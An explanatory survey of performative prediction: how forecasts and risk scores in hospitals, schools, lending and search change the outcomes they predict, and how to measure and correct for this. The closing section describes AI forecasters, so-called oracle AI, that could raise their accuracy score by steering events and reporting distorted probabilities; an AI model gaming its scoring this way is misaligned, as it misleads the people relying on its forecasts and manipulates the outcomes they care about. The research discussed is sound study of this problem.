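The scores settle at 28.6%, which is performatively stable. This leads to about 46 more bad outcomes per 1,000 such patients than keeping the first model would. The doctors also do less work. Nobody decided to accept more bad outcomes in exchange for less work, though that might be reasonable if the treatment is expensive.

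Liley and colleagues show that the scores swing between two values instead of converging if, near the stable score, each extra point of predicted risk leads doctors to reduce the actual risk by a point or more. Even when the scores converge, using them to allocate limited care generally doesn't prevent as many bad outcomes as possible.

A hospital may also wrongly reject a better model. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting method improves from one version to the next but measured performance gets worse, because the earlier model has changed the data. They suggest that a hospital could sometimes keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. Doctors would act on the old score first, then use the new one to judge the remaining risk. For the invented patient, a second score of 24% would then be correct. But each round adds more treatment, so treatment costs could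 keep growing, and under some assumptions the scores become chaotic.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) distinguishes the *deployment effect*, the change in the average outcome from using a model at all, from the *retraining effect*, the change from replacing it with a new version. In the paper's simulated example, doctors could prevent the bad outcome in every patient the model flagged. Deploying the first model cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%. The retraining data therefore contained few bad outcomes among high-risk patients, so the retrained model underestimated their risk and the rate rose again.

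In a larger simulation, Akhil Vaid and colleagues used real data on 130,000 critical care admissions in two US health systems and simulated how a model predicting deaths would affect patients' care. After retraining, the model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients who would survive, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023).

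### How much harm has been documented

The pneumonia project came closest to harming real patients, but its researchers caught the problem before they used the neural networks on anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, like Balcarcel and colleagues, show that a deployed model could harm patients by fulfilling its own predictions, but neither group reports a case in which one is known to have done so. Their examples have a realistic basis, since van Amsterdam and colleagues cite a 1966 study for the claim that fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

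The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because few people have looked for it. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Wu and colleagues of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2020. Hardly any of the evaluations took place after deployment. The benefits are also poorly documented. Balcarcel and colleagues write that there is little evidence that models in intensive care have improved outcomes.

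When researchers do check a deployed model, its accuracy alone may not show whether it works well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a study of a widely used sepsis model in hospital patients. Poor accuracy in such a study could mean that the model works badly in new hospitals, or that doctors who saw its warnings prevented some of the cases it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's advice. If they rarely do, the advice can't explain much of the decline in accuracy.

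### Trials and models of treatment effects

The most direct remedy is to test the use of a model as one would test a drug. In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers randomly assign hospitals, wards or doctors to have access to the model or not, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. They randomise groups rather than individual patients because a doctor who learns from the model's scores may also start to treat patients without scores differently. The trial measures the combined effect of the predictions, the threshold and the doctors' reactions, and researchers don't need to understand what causes it.

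Such trials are large. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40%, as at the cancer centre. If researchers instead randomised hospitals with 100 patients each, and 5% of the variation in survival was between hospitals, they would need 23 hospitals and nearly 2,300 patients in each arm.

Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can be costly or unethical and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A result from one group of hospitals may not apply to others, and running a trial for every update would be impractical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still consider cluster trials the best test and suggest smaller clinical studies where cluster trials aren't feasible.

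Liley and colleagues propose an easier way to keep a model up to date by leaving a random set of patients unscored and fitting each new model only to them. This avoids the bias from earlier models, but these patients lose whatever benefit the model brings. If the score would have cut their risk from 40% to 24%, withholding it from 1,000 patients would lead to 160 more bad outcomes.

Developers can also change what the model predicts. A *prediction under intervention* estimates a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. For a fast tumour, it would give 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. A *treatment-effect model* estimates the difference between these two figures, which is 20 points for fast tumours and zero for slow ones. With either model, the centre would have known which patients to keep treating.

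The centre couldn't have built such a model from its own records, though, because it had treated everyone. It would have needed data from a randomised trial, or from other hospitals that treated some patients and not others. Using other hospitals' records means assuming that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of treatment and survival. (The next section covers methods for estimating effects without a trial.) Differences in the treatment's effect between patients are also hard to measure. If a trial's patients fall into two equal groups, estimating the difference between the groups' treatment effects takes about four times as many patients as estimating the average effect with the same precision.

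The FDA's guiding principles from 2021 and 2023 provide for monitoring after deployment and for updates planned in advance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined these principles and a 2023 paper by the European Medicines Agency, and concluded that the monitoring in these documents is mostly or entirely about predictive performance. The cancer centre could have met such a requirement by reporting that its model's AUC had risen from 0.60 to 0.71. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well.

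Reporting standards have a similar gap. In July 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues noted that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on prediction models, doesn't require authors to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments might affect its later performance. They want future rules to include continuous auditing, surveillance after deployment and periodic recalibration. But recalibration has to account for treatment, since in their own ECMO example recalibration lowered the predicted survival from 9% to 0%.

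## Estimating the effect of a prediction from recorded data

An institution that wants to replace a model often has, like the cancer centre, thousands of records that all come from one policy. It wants to predict, without running a trial, how outcomes would change under the new model.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when the records are enough. They treat the prediction as the treatment and try to estimate

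E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This function gives the average outcome for people with features x if they all received the prediction ŷ. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as Kim and Perdomo's p*(x, ŷ). Before deploying a new model, a lender that knew this function could compute the model's prediction for each past applicant and use the function to work out how many would default. Like p*, the approach covers only the decision route and leaves out any effect of other people's predictions.

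### The error from ignoring the effect

Suppose people with features x have an average outcome of g(x) + αŷ, so that α is the strength of the prediction's effect. An analyst who has the features and outcomes but not the predictions will learn g(x) plus α times the *old* prediction. Once the new model is in use, the average outcome is g(x) plus α times the *new* prediction. With squared loss, the switch therefore raises the analyst's error by

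α² × the average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

If α = 0.5 and the two predictions differ by 0.2 for everyone, the error rises by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. More records of the same kind don't reduce this extra error. For other losses that are smooth and strongly convex, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form. The extra error disappears only if α is zero or the two models make the same predictions. A performatively stable model can therefore keep predicting well even if nobody has measured α.

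### Why one model's records are not enough

The obvious remedy is to record the predictions and use them as an extra input, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call *predicting from predictions*. In one respect, this is easier than estimating the effect of a drug from hospital records. Doctors may choose a treatment because a patient looks frail, without recording that reason. An automated model uses only recorded features, so once the analyst accounts for them, nothing else can have influenced both the prediction and the outcome.

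But the analyst also needs *overlap*, meaning similar people who received different predictions. A deterministic model never provides it, because it always gives the same prediction for the same features. The lender's model flagged every applicant with a short credit history, and 20% of them defaulted. The records would look the same whether the high interest rate raised their default rate from 10%, had no effect, or lowered it from 30%.

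Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, one cannot identify the effect of a deterministic model's predictions from its records. Whatever the true effect is, a formula that uses only the features can fit the records as well as one that also includes the prediction. They then describe three situations in which the effect can be identified.

### Random predictions

If the old model's predictions were partly random, people with the same features received different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. Some institutions already add random noise to protect privacy. The analyst can evaluate a new model only if the noise was wide enough that the old model could have given each person the new prediction. If the noise changed predictions by at most 0.1, the analyst can't tell from the data what would happen if someone's prediction changed by 0.3.

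If the score affects people only through a decision, such as whether they get a loan, its effect can also be estimated when the decision is partly random. Luck in the features can also make the estimate possible, as when two equally able students get different SAT scores, but the analyst then needs to know how the luck is distributed.

The estimate is imprecise when the predictions contain only a little noise. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.02 with 200,000 records but 0.14 with 5,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects that are too small to detect with the number of people available, such as the lender's one-point difference in default rates with fewer than 7,000 borrowers at each rate.

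Random predictions may also be unacceptable. In lending they would mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents.

A trial that randomises individuals can also miss effects between people. Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.3 for each point of their own prediction and by 0.2 for each point of their neighbours' average prediction. A new model that raises everyone's prediction by 0.1 will raise outcomes by 0.05, but a trial that changes one person's prediction at a time will measure a rise of only 0.03. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that records from a model used on everyone can capture the full effect if neighbours tend to get the same predictions and the effect is otherwise identifiable. Where people compete for limited help, as in a school with few tutors, a trial on individuals would instead overestimate the benefit.

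### A complicated model and a simple truth

Even a deterministic model can reveal its effect if it is more complex than the relationship between the features and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic model and a linear outcome. With invented numbers, let

- ŷ = x² + x be the prediction, and
- y = x + 0.5ŷ be the outcome.

If the model is ŷ = x + x², the recorded outcomes are y = 1.5x + 0.5x². The analyst doesn't know the effects of x and the prediction on the outcome, but assumes both are linear. The 0.5x² in the outcome can then come only from the x² in the prediction, so the prediction's effect must be 0.5. That accounts for 0.5x of the 1.5x, which leaves a direct effect of 1 for x. If the model had been ŷ = x instead, the recorded outcomes would be y = 1.5x, and any two effects that add up to 1.5 would fit.

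Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider this situation common, because modern models often have more parameters than they need. But the argument fails if the direct effect is curved. Suppose the prediction has no effect and the outcome is 1.5x + 0.5x². The records are identical to those in the example, so the analyst still concludes that the prediction's effect is 0.5. If the institution then switched to the model ŷ = x, the analyst would expect an outcome of 1.5 at x = 1, but the actual outcome would be 2. This risk is serious because the institution trained its model to predict the outcome, so when the model is curved, the most likely reason is that the outcome is curved too.

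### A jump at a threshold

Many institutions turn a score into a few categories. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to anyone with a credit score below 600. Default becomes gradually less common as scores rise, but it drops suddenly from 16% just below 600 to 11% just above. Borrowers on either side of the cutoff are nearly identical apart from the rate they pay, so the higher rate seems to raise the chance of default by about 5 percentage points. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

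Regression discontinuity requires that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. The New York exam marks described earlier would not meet this requirement, because teachers had raised selected students' marks above the pass mark.

The jump also shows the effect only for people near the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same effect holds for everyone if the effects of the features and of the prediction add up. This assumption fails in the cancer example, because radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours but not those with slow-growing ones. An estimate from patients in the middle would be wrong for both groups. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates to guide small changes to a model, then collecting new data before changing it further.

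### Tests on census records

To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used 195,665 records from a US Census Bureau survey in California. They took the features from the survey but simulated the predictions and their effect on income. They fitted forecasts to data produced under one model and tested them on data produced under another. They had trained the second model on randomly shuffled incomes, so its predictions were very different.

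In the first test, the deployed model was deterministic and linear, and the true relationship was also linear, so none of the three remedies applied. Adding the prediction as an input made the forecasts worse. Every way of dividing the effect between the features and the prediction fitted the records, and the fitted forecast attributed all of it to the prediction.

Suppose α = 0.5 and a person's features alone would give an outcome of 1. The old model predicts 1, so the recorded outcome averages 1.5. If the new model predicts 0, the outcome will average 1. The forecast that doesn't use the prediction is still 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. The forecast that uses the prediction was fitted to multiply it by 1.5, so it is now 0, which is 1 too low and gives four times the squared error.

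The researchers then changed the deployed model by adding random noise to its predictions, giving it quadratic terms, or rounding its predictions to four values. In each case, the forecast that used the prediction became as accurate as one trained directly on the new model's data. With about 200,000 records, very small amounts of noise were enough. With 5,000 records, the forecasts grew less accurate and more erratic as the new model differed more from the old one.

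Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also tried fitting a relationship of the wrong form. Including the prediction still usually helped, but it hurt slightly when the effect was very weak. The tests agree with the theory about both when the method works and when it fails. They can't show how often real records meet the conditions, because the researchers chose the effects themselves.

### Correcting for a decision aid already in use

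A hospital that retrains a warning system wants to know each patient's risk without the warning, but its records show the risk with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the features and outcomes recorded under the deployed system are not enough to determine this baseline risk. The hospital can recover it by also finding out what doctors would have done without the warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment cuts a certain type of patient's risk of death from 40% to 10%. Doctors who see the score treat 80% of these patients, so 16% die, and an ordinary refit would predict 16%. The correction has three steps:

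1. From the current records, estimate the risk for treated and untreated patients of this type, which gives 10% and 40%.
2. For a sample of patients, ask doctors what they would do before showing them the score. Suppose they would treat 20%.
3. Combine the two: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%.

With many features, the first and last steps each use a regression, so Boeken and colleagues call the method *repeated regression*. A hospital can also use it before deploying a system, by showing the score to a second doctor who isn't treating the patient and recording what that doctor would prescribe. The same approach can correct for missing outcomes, such as those of a lender's rejected applicants, if the records contain every variable that links the selection to the outcome.

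The score must affect patients only through the recorded treatment, and the hospital must have recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, a patient's frailty influenced both but nobody recorded it. Doctors may also act differently from how they say they act.

Overlap is needed here too, because step 1 requires both treated and untreated patients of each type. Boeken and colleagues report that, in the simulation described earlier, their method correctly estimated the first model's benefit and predicted that naive retraining would undo it. But the simulation as published doesn't satisfy their overlap condition. Nobody is treated before deployment and everyone above the threshold is treated afterwards, so the estimates can't come from comparing similar treated and untreated people.

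### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Predicting from predictions requires stored predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public datasets rarely include them. Wisconsin's education department kept those from its Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to predict whether each pupil would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who had received a score in eighth grade, the last year before high school, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

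The system labelled about 11% of pupils as high risk and 6% as moderate risk. Fewer than 70% of the high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and 97% of the rest. The system therefore ranked pupils well, but because the groups differed to begin with, we can't infer from these graduation rates whether the label helped anyone.

To separate the two, Perdomo and colleagues used the system's threshold of 0.785. Each predicted chance of graduating came with a margin of error, usually about 0.03. A pupil counted as high risk if even the upper end of the range was below the threshold, and as low risk if even the lower end was above it. So the high-risk label began at a predicted chance of about 75.5%, and pupils just above and just below that point were very similar. The main analysis compared pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that looked at the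 scores at least once a year:

| Change of label | Distance from cutoff | Pupils | Effect on graduation rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |

An increase of 5 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, and the estimate halves when the comparison includes pupils further from the cutoff.

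The uncertainty comes partly from the design, which has to estimate the trend on each side of the cutoff as well as the jump. Judging by the reported interval, the study would have needed about 7,700 pupils near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points. If the state had instead given the label to a random half of the 1,888 pupils, the study would have had roughly the same chance.

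Checks supported the comparison. Scores didn't bunch near the cutoffs, and pupils on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds. Still, the result gives little evidence about pupils with much lower scores, who may have needed help most.

Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions. The department retrained its model every year on the five most recent groups of pupils with known outcomes, so similar pupils could get somewhat different scores in different years. Adding the predictions as inputs left the squared error at 0.052 and raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. The researchers caution that the yearly differences may not have been random enough for the test to work.

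The test was also not sensitive enough to detect an effect of this size. If 11% of pupils had the high-risk label and it raised their graduation rate by 5 percentage points, knowing who had the label could reduce the squared error by at most about 0.0002.

The records don't show why the effect might be small. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, although the system ran from 2012 to 2023. Schools may have offered help that didn't work, or hardly any help. Boeken and colleagues' correction would need the missing information about how schools responded.

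Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have been no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite one trial, in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, that found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured. The schools had trouble implementing the system.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores at all. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Among the 11% of pupils this model ranked lowest, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the lowest-ranked 11% under a model that also used individual features. If help raised any of these pupils' chances of graduating by 5 percentage points, choosing pupils with either model would produce the same number of extra graduates. An equal effect in both groups is plausible, but the study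 doesn't measure it. The simpler model would also overlook struggling pupils in good schools.

### Search rankings

Effects are easier to measure online, where outcomes arrive within seconds. A search engine predicts which pages a user will find relevant and puts the most promising first, but people also click on a page *because* it comes first. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search ads to measure this effect. Being in the top slot rather than the second gave an ad 0.0048 more clicks per viewing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.023.

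*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on ordinary search results, run without the search companies' help. A browser extension rearranged the page at random before the user saw it. Over five months, the extension collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly all on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On Bing, moving the top result down one place lowered its share by 26 points, but that estimate is much less certain because only about 1% of the clicks came from Bing.

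A company would overestimate its own influence if it attributed the whole gap between the top two results in ordinary click records to their positions. Judging by the reported effects, the result that Google ranks second normally gets about 15% of clicks, about 28 points less than the top result. When the two changed places, the top result lost only 19 points, so part of the gap reflects how useful the pages are.

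The opposite mistake is also possible. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so judging a ranking by clicks alone would support several different rankings. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did in that position, which suggests that Google's order did reflect relevance.

A competition case prompted the experiment. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, which appeared in prominent boxes while rival services moved down the page. For searches that normally show such a box, the researchers compared clicks on the top result when the page had no boxes or ads with clicks on the same result when the page had both and ranked it one place lower. It received 66% fewer clicks in the second case.

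The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical users. The experiment also measures the effect of changing a few pages without users noticing. If an engine ranked worse results first every day, its users might learn to scroll further down or switch to a competitor, which would shrink the effect of position.

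## Why an accurate forecast can still be a bad one

An institution that knew how its predictions change outcomes could publish only those that come true after people act on them. Long before machine learning, economists debated whether such predictions exist. Finding them is easier than judging whether they are good.

### Can a published forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought any forecast published with enough authority would change what people do, and so change the economy it described. If a respected institute forecasts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it.

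In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a reply about prices, and Herbert Simon published one about elections. They showed that a public forecast can come true if the outcome responds to it *continuously*, meaning that tiny changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%. For each point that the forecast rises above 50%, she loses a quarter of a point, because some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need them. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 58% would be accurate because it would lead to a vote of exactly 58%, which makes it a *fixed point* of the voters' response.

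In general, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast comes true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows a forecast of ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when the forecast is 0, because the outcome can't be lower, and at most zero when the forecast is 1, because the outcome can't be higher. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast comes true.

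This refutes the claim that public forecasts must defeat themselves. It doesn't show how a forecaster who doesn't know R can find a fixed point, and there may be several.

### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because an alarming forecast makes depositors withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both perfectly calibrated. Among 1,000 such banks, about 100 fail after the first forecast and about 900 after the second. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Both are performatively stable, and they are also performatively optimal because no other forecast has a lower error. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the 10% forecast, even though about 800 fewer banks fail after it.

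An alarming forecast that sets off the run can even be more accurate than a reassuring one. If it raised the chance of failure to 95%, its error would be 0.0475, about half that of the reassuring forecast. Similarly, the AUC of the cancer centre's model rose as more patients died.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a continuous version of the bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the paper's formula, a forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 71.8% chance. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the latest rate would approach 10% if it started below 60% and 90% if it started above, so its first forecast could determine whether the bank survives.

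### Accurate forecasts without a fixed point

The 1954 argument works only if the response is continuous, but many institutions act only when a score crosses a threshold. In 2025, Perdomo proved that accurate forecasting is possible even in those cases, without much more data or computing time than ordinary prediction takes.

The proof covers the decision route, where predictions affect outcomes but not features. It judges accuracy by a collection of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the prediction p, with values between −1 and 1. A forecaster passes if, for every test in the collection,

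|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. A test that always equals 1 checks whether predictions match outcomes on average. One that equals 1 for pupils with poor attendance and 0 for the rest checks the same thing within that group. Other tests focus on a range of predictions, to see whether events given a chance of around 30% happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster who passes a whole collection of such tests is *multicalibrated*.

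One algorithm that achieves this, published by Vovk and colleagues in 2005, learns from its past errors:

1. For each prediction it could make about a new person, it adds up its past errors, y − p. Cases count for more if they resemble the new one in both features and prediction.
2. A positive total means that similar predictions have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high.
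3. It chooses the prediction for which the total is zero. If the total is positive even for a prediction of 1, it predicts 1, and if it is negative even for 0, it predicts 0.

Whatever the outcome, the new error can't reinforce the errors that have built up. The average error over n cases therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if an adversary sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. To make predictions for new people, Perdomo's forecaster picks at random among the rules the algorithm used for those n cases.

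Step 3 relies on the same fact as the 1954 argument, that a total changing continuously from positive to negative must be zero somewhere. But now only the algorithm's weighting of past cases has to be continuous, and the forecaster controls that, so the argument works even if people's responses change abruptly.

Perdomo gives an example in which no single forecast matches the event's true probability. The true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. If the forecaster chooses between 50% and 50.1% with equal probability, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%.

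Each number is still wrong by a point, but the forecaster passes because a test that varies continuously with the prediction has almost the same value at 50% and 50.1%, so the two errors cancel out. Perdomo's introduction describes the result as covering all bounded tests, but the formal theorem covers only continuous ones. In this example, no forecaster could pass a test that equals 1 for forecasts up to 50% and −1 for higher ones, because the result is always 0.01. Perdomo's theorem guarantees only that errors balance out among forecasts too similar for the tests to distinguish, so it is compatible with Morgenstern's worry that every published number might be wrong.

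The result can also be undesirable. The random forecast has a squared error of about 0.25, roughly the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, giving a squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good performance requires steering outcomes as well as matching them.

But choosing a forecast for its low error isn't enough either. A forecast of 100% would make the event happen 99% of the time, so its error would also be 0.01. If the event is dropping out of school, this forecast leads to 990 dropouts per 1,000 pupils, while the other leads to 10.

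### Choosing a prediction for its effect

The obvious remedy is to specify which outcomes are better and choose predictions that bring them about. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* does this by letting the loss measure something other than accuracy. If Y = 1 means graduating, minimising an expected loss of 1 − Y selects the prediction that leads to the most graduates, even if it is a poor forecast.

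Suppose a school can give a pupil a score of 40% or 80%, and tutors everyone who gets 40%. This pupil has a 70% chance of graduating with tutoring and a 60% chance without it. The best score depends on the goal:

| Goal | Expected loss, score of 40% | Expected loss, score of 80% | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 0.30 | 0.28 | 80% |
| More graduates | 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% |
| More graduates, if tutoring costs as much as 0.15 of a graduation is worth | 0.45 | 0.40 | 80% |

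All three rows use the same two probabilities, which are values of the function p*(x, ŷ). A school that knew this function could change its goal without training a new model.

The true function may be too complicated to learn, but Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler one can be enough to make nearly optimal decisions. Their *performative omnipredictor* is a single model that gives such decisions for every goal on a list. "Nearly optimal" means almost as good as the best rule in some chosen class, so the guarantee is worth little if that class contains no good rules. The model's size depends on the complexity of the goals and rules and on the number of possible decisions, but not on the complexity of the true function.

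The learning method needs data from an experiment that assigned decisions at random. The number of cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, so adding goals requires little extra data. The theory covers only the effects that forecasts have through decisions, and it assumes yes-or-no outcomes and only a few possible decisions.

Scores chosen for their effect can misinform people who take them literally. The score of 40% gets the pupil a tutor, but 70% of such pupils graduate, so it isn't an honest forecast and would mislead parents who read it as one. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute, in which Khosrowi criticises both those who welcome a model's influence and those who want to counteract it. Welcoming it may let the forecaster's values undermine the model's credibility, while counteracting it may give up real benefits.

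### Separate forecasts for each action

The school could avoid the problem by publishing both probabilities, 70% with tutoring and 60% without. These are *conditional forecasts*, like the predictions under intervention that would have helped the cancer centre. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when such forecasts can be correct even though people act on them.

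Their example is an epidemic. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right. (A forecaster who alternated at random between 50% and 50.1% would still pass Perdomo's continuous tests, although many cases would always follow one forecast and few would always follow the other.)

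Now suppose the forecaster publishes two numbers, a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government orders distancing, there are few cases, and the forecast is right. The forecast still influences the government's choice, but it doesn't change what would happen under either policy.

This works because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, many outbreaks without a distancing order will stay small, and the forecast of 100% will be wrong. If the forecaster lowers the percentage, people will become less cautious and the true figure will rise.

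Conditioning on the decision can also fail if a hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose officials have hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. After a mild forecast, they order distancing only if the reports are alarming, so the outbreaks with distancing are the most dangerous. After a grim forecast, they always order it, so the outbreaks with distancing are of average danger. The share of outbreaks that grow large despite distancing therefore depends on the forecast.

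Boeken and colleagues prove that if all we know is the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if accounting for the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. In other graphs, a correct forecast may or may not exist.

### When forecasters gain by misleading

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may get a better score by publishing a different one. Under a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

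Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) to show how a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse outcome. In medical terms, suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and doctors use whichever has the higher forecast cure rate. An honest forecaster leads them to use A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the doctors use B. The forecast for B is correct, and the expected error falls to 0.1875 because B usually fails, which makes its outcome easier to predict. Half as many patients recover, and nobody discovers the false claim about A because no patient receives it.

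Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents misreporting for every way in which a forecast might affect decisions. They suggest two alternatives:

- *Pay for results.* If the forecaster's pay depends on the number of cures, it is best to get the doctors to choose A. But forecasts of 90% for A and 10% for B would earn just as much as honest ones. A bonus for accuracy on the chosen treatment makes the forecaster report 50% for A, as long as the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference in cures.
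- *Score only the gap between forecasts and observed rates.* The errors of 0.25 and 0.1875 consist entirely of the randomness of the outcomes. Over many patients, one can estimate this randomness and subtract it, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering doctors towards B.

With either method, a lone forecaster has no incentive to be honest about a treatment that nobody receives. Doctors could check that forecast by sometimes choosing treatments at random, but about 25 fewer patients would be cured for every 100 who got B instead of A. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes that several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering doctors towards the more predictable treatment, because that makes its rivals' task easier too.

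### How far a firm can steer people

A forecaster can profit from steering only if people respond. Morgenstern noticed that a forecaster with a monopoly has more influence than one with competitors. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner later turned this idea into a measure in *Performative Power*. For each action a firm could take, they average how much each person's data would change. The firm's *performative power* is the largest such average.

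Suppose a video platform is considering two changes to its feed. One would change everyone's weekly news viewing by an hour. The other would change it by six hours for a quarter of users and leave the rest unaffected. The average changes are 1 and 1.5 hours, so if these are the only options, the platform's performative power over news viewing is the larger of the two, 1.5 hours. Performative power counts increases and decreases alike, and doesn't measure whether users are better or worse off.

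Under certain conditions on the loss, performative power limits how much a firm can lower its performative risk by steering people. A firm with no performative power can only learn to predict people as they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a company that has to accept the market price.

In a simple model of strategic classification, a firm has the most power when it is a monopoly, and being able to treat users individually increases that power. Good alternatives reduce it, and if two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, so one new competitor wouldn't necessarily remove a platform's power.

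The definition takes the maximum over all the firm's actions, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound. In the search experiment, moving the top result down one place and adding boxes and ads cut its clicks by 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure in an example about a shopping site that competes with Google's own service. They assume that the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70% of that traffic. Google could then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 = 30% of the site's search traffic. A real investigation would have to measure the assumed figures.

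### AI systems that could change what they predict

Some researchers have proposed building *oracle AI*, advanced systems that would only make forecasts, as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals in the world. But a system scored on accuracy could also raise its score by making events easier to forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues study what a forecaster would report if it knew how its forecast would affect the event and wanted the best possible score under a proper scoring rule. In the coin example, the highest-scoring forecast was 83% for an outcome that then happened 77% of the time. They prove that when the event's response to the forecast is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the highest-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the resulting probabilities, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

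For yes-or-no events with squared error and a linear response, the error equals the feedback strength times the forecast's distance from 50%. If the strength is 0.2 and the best forecast is 90%, that forecast is 8 points too high. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the average error was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7.

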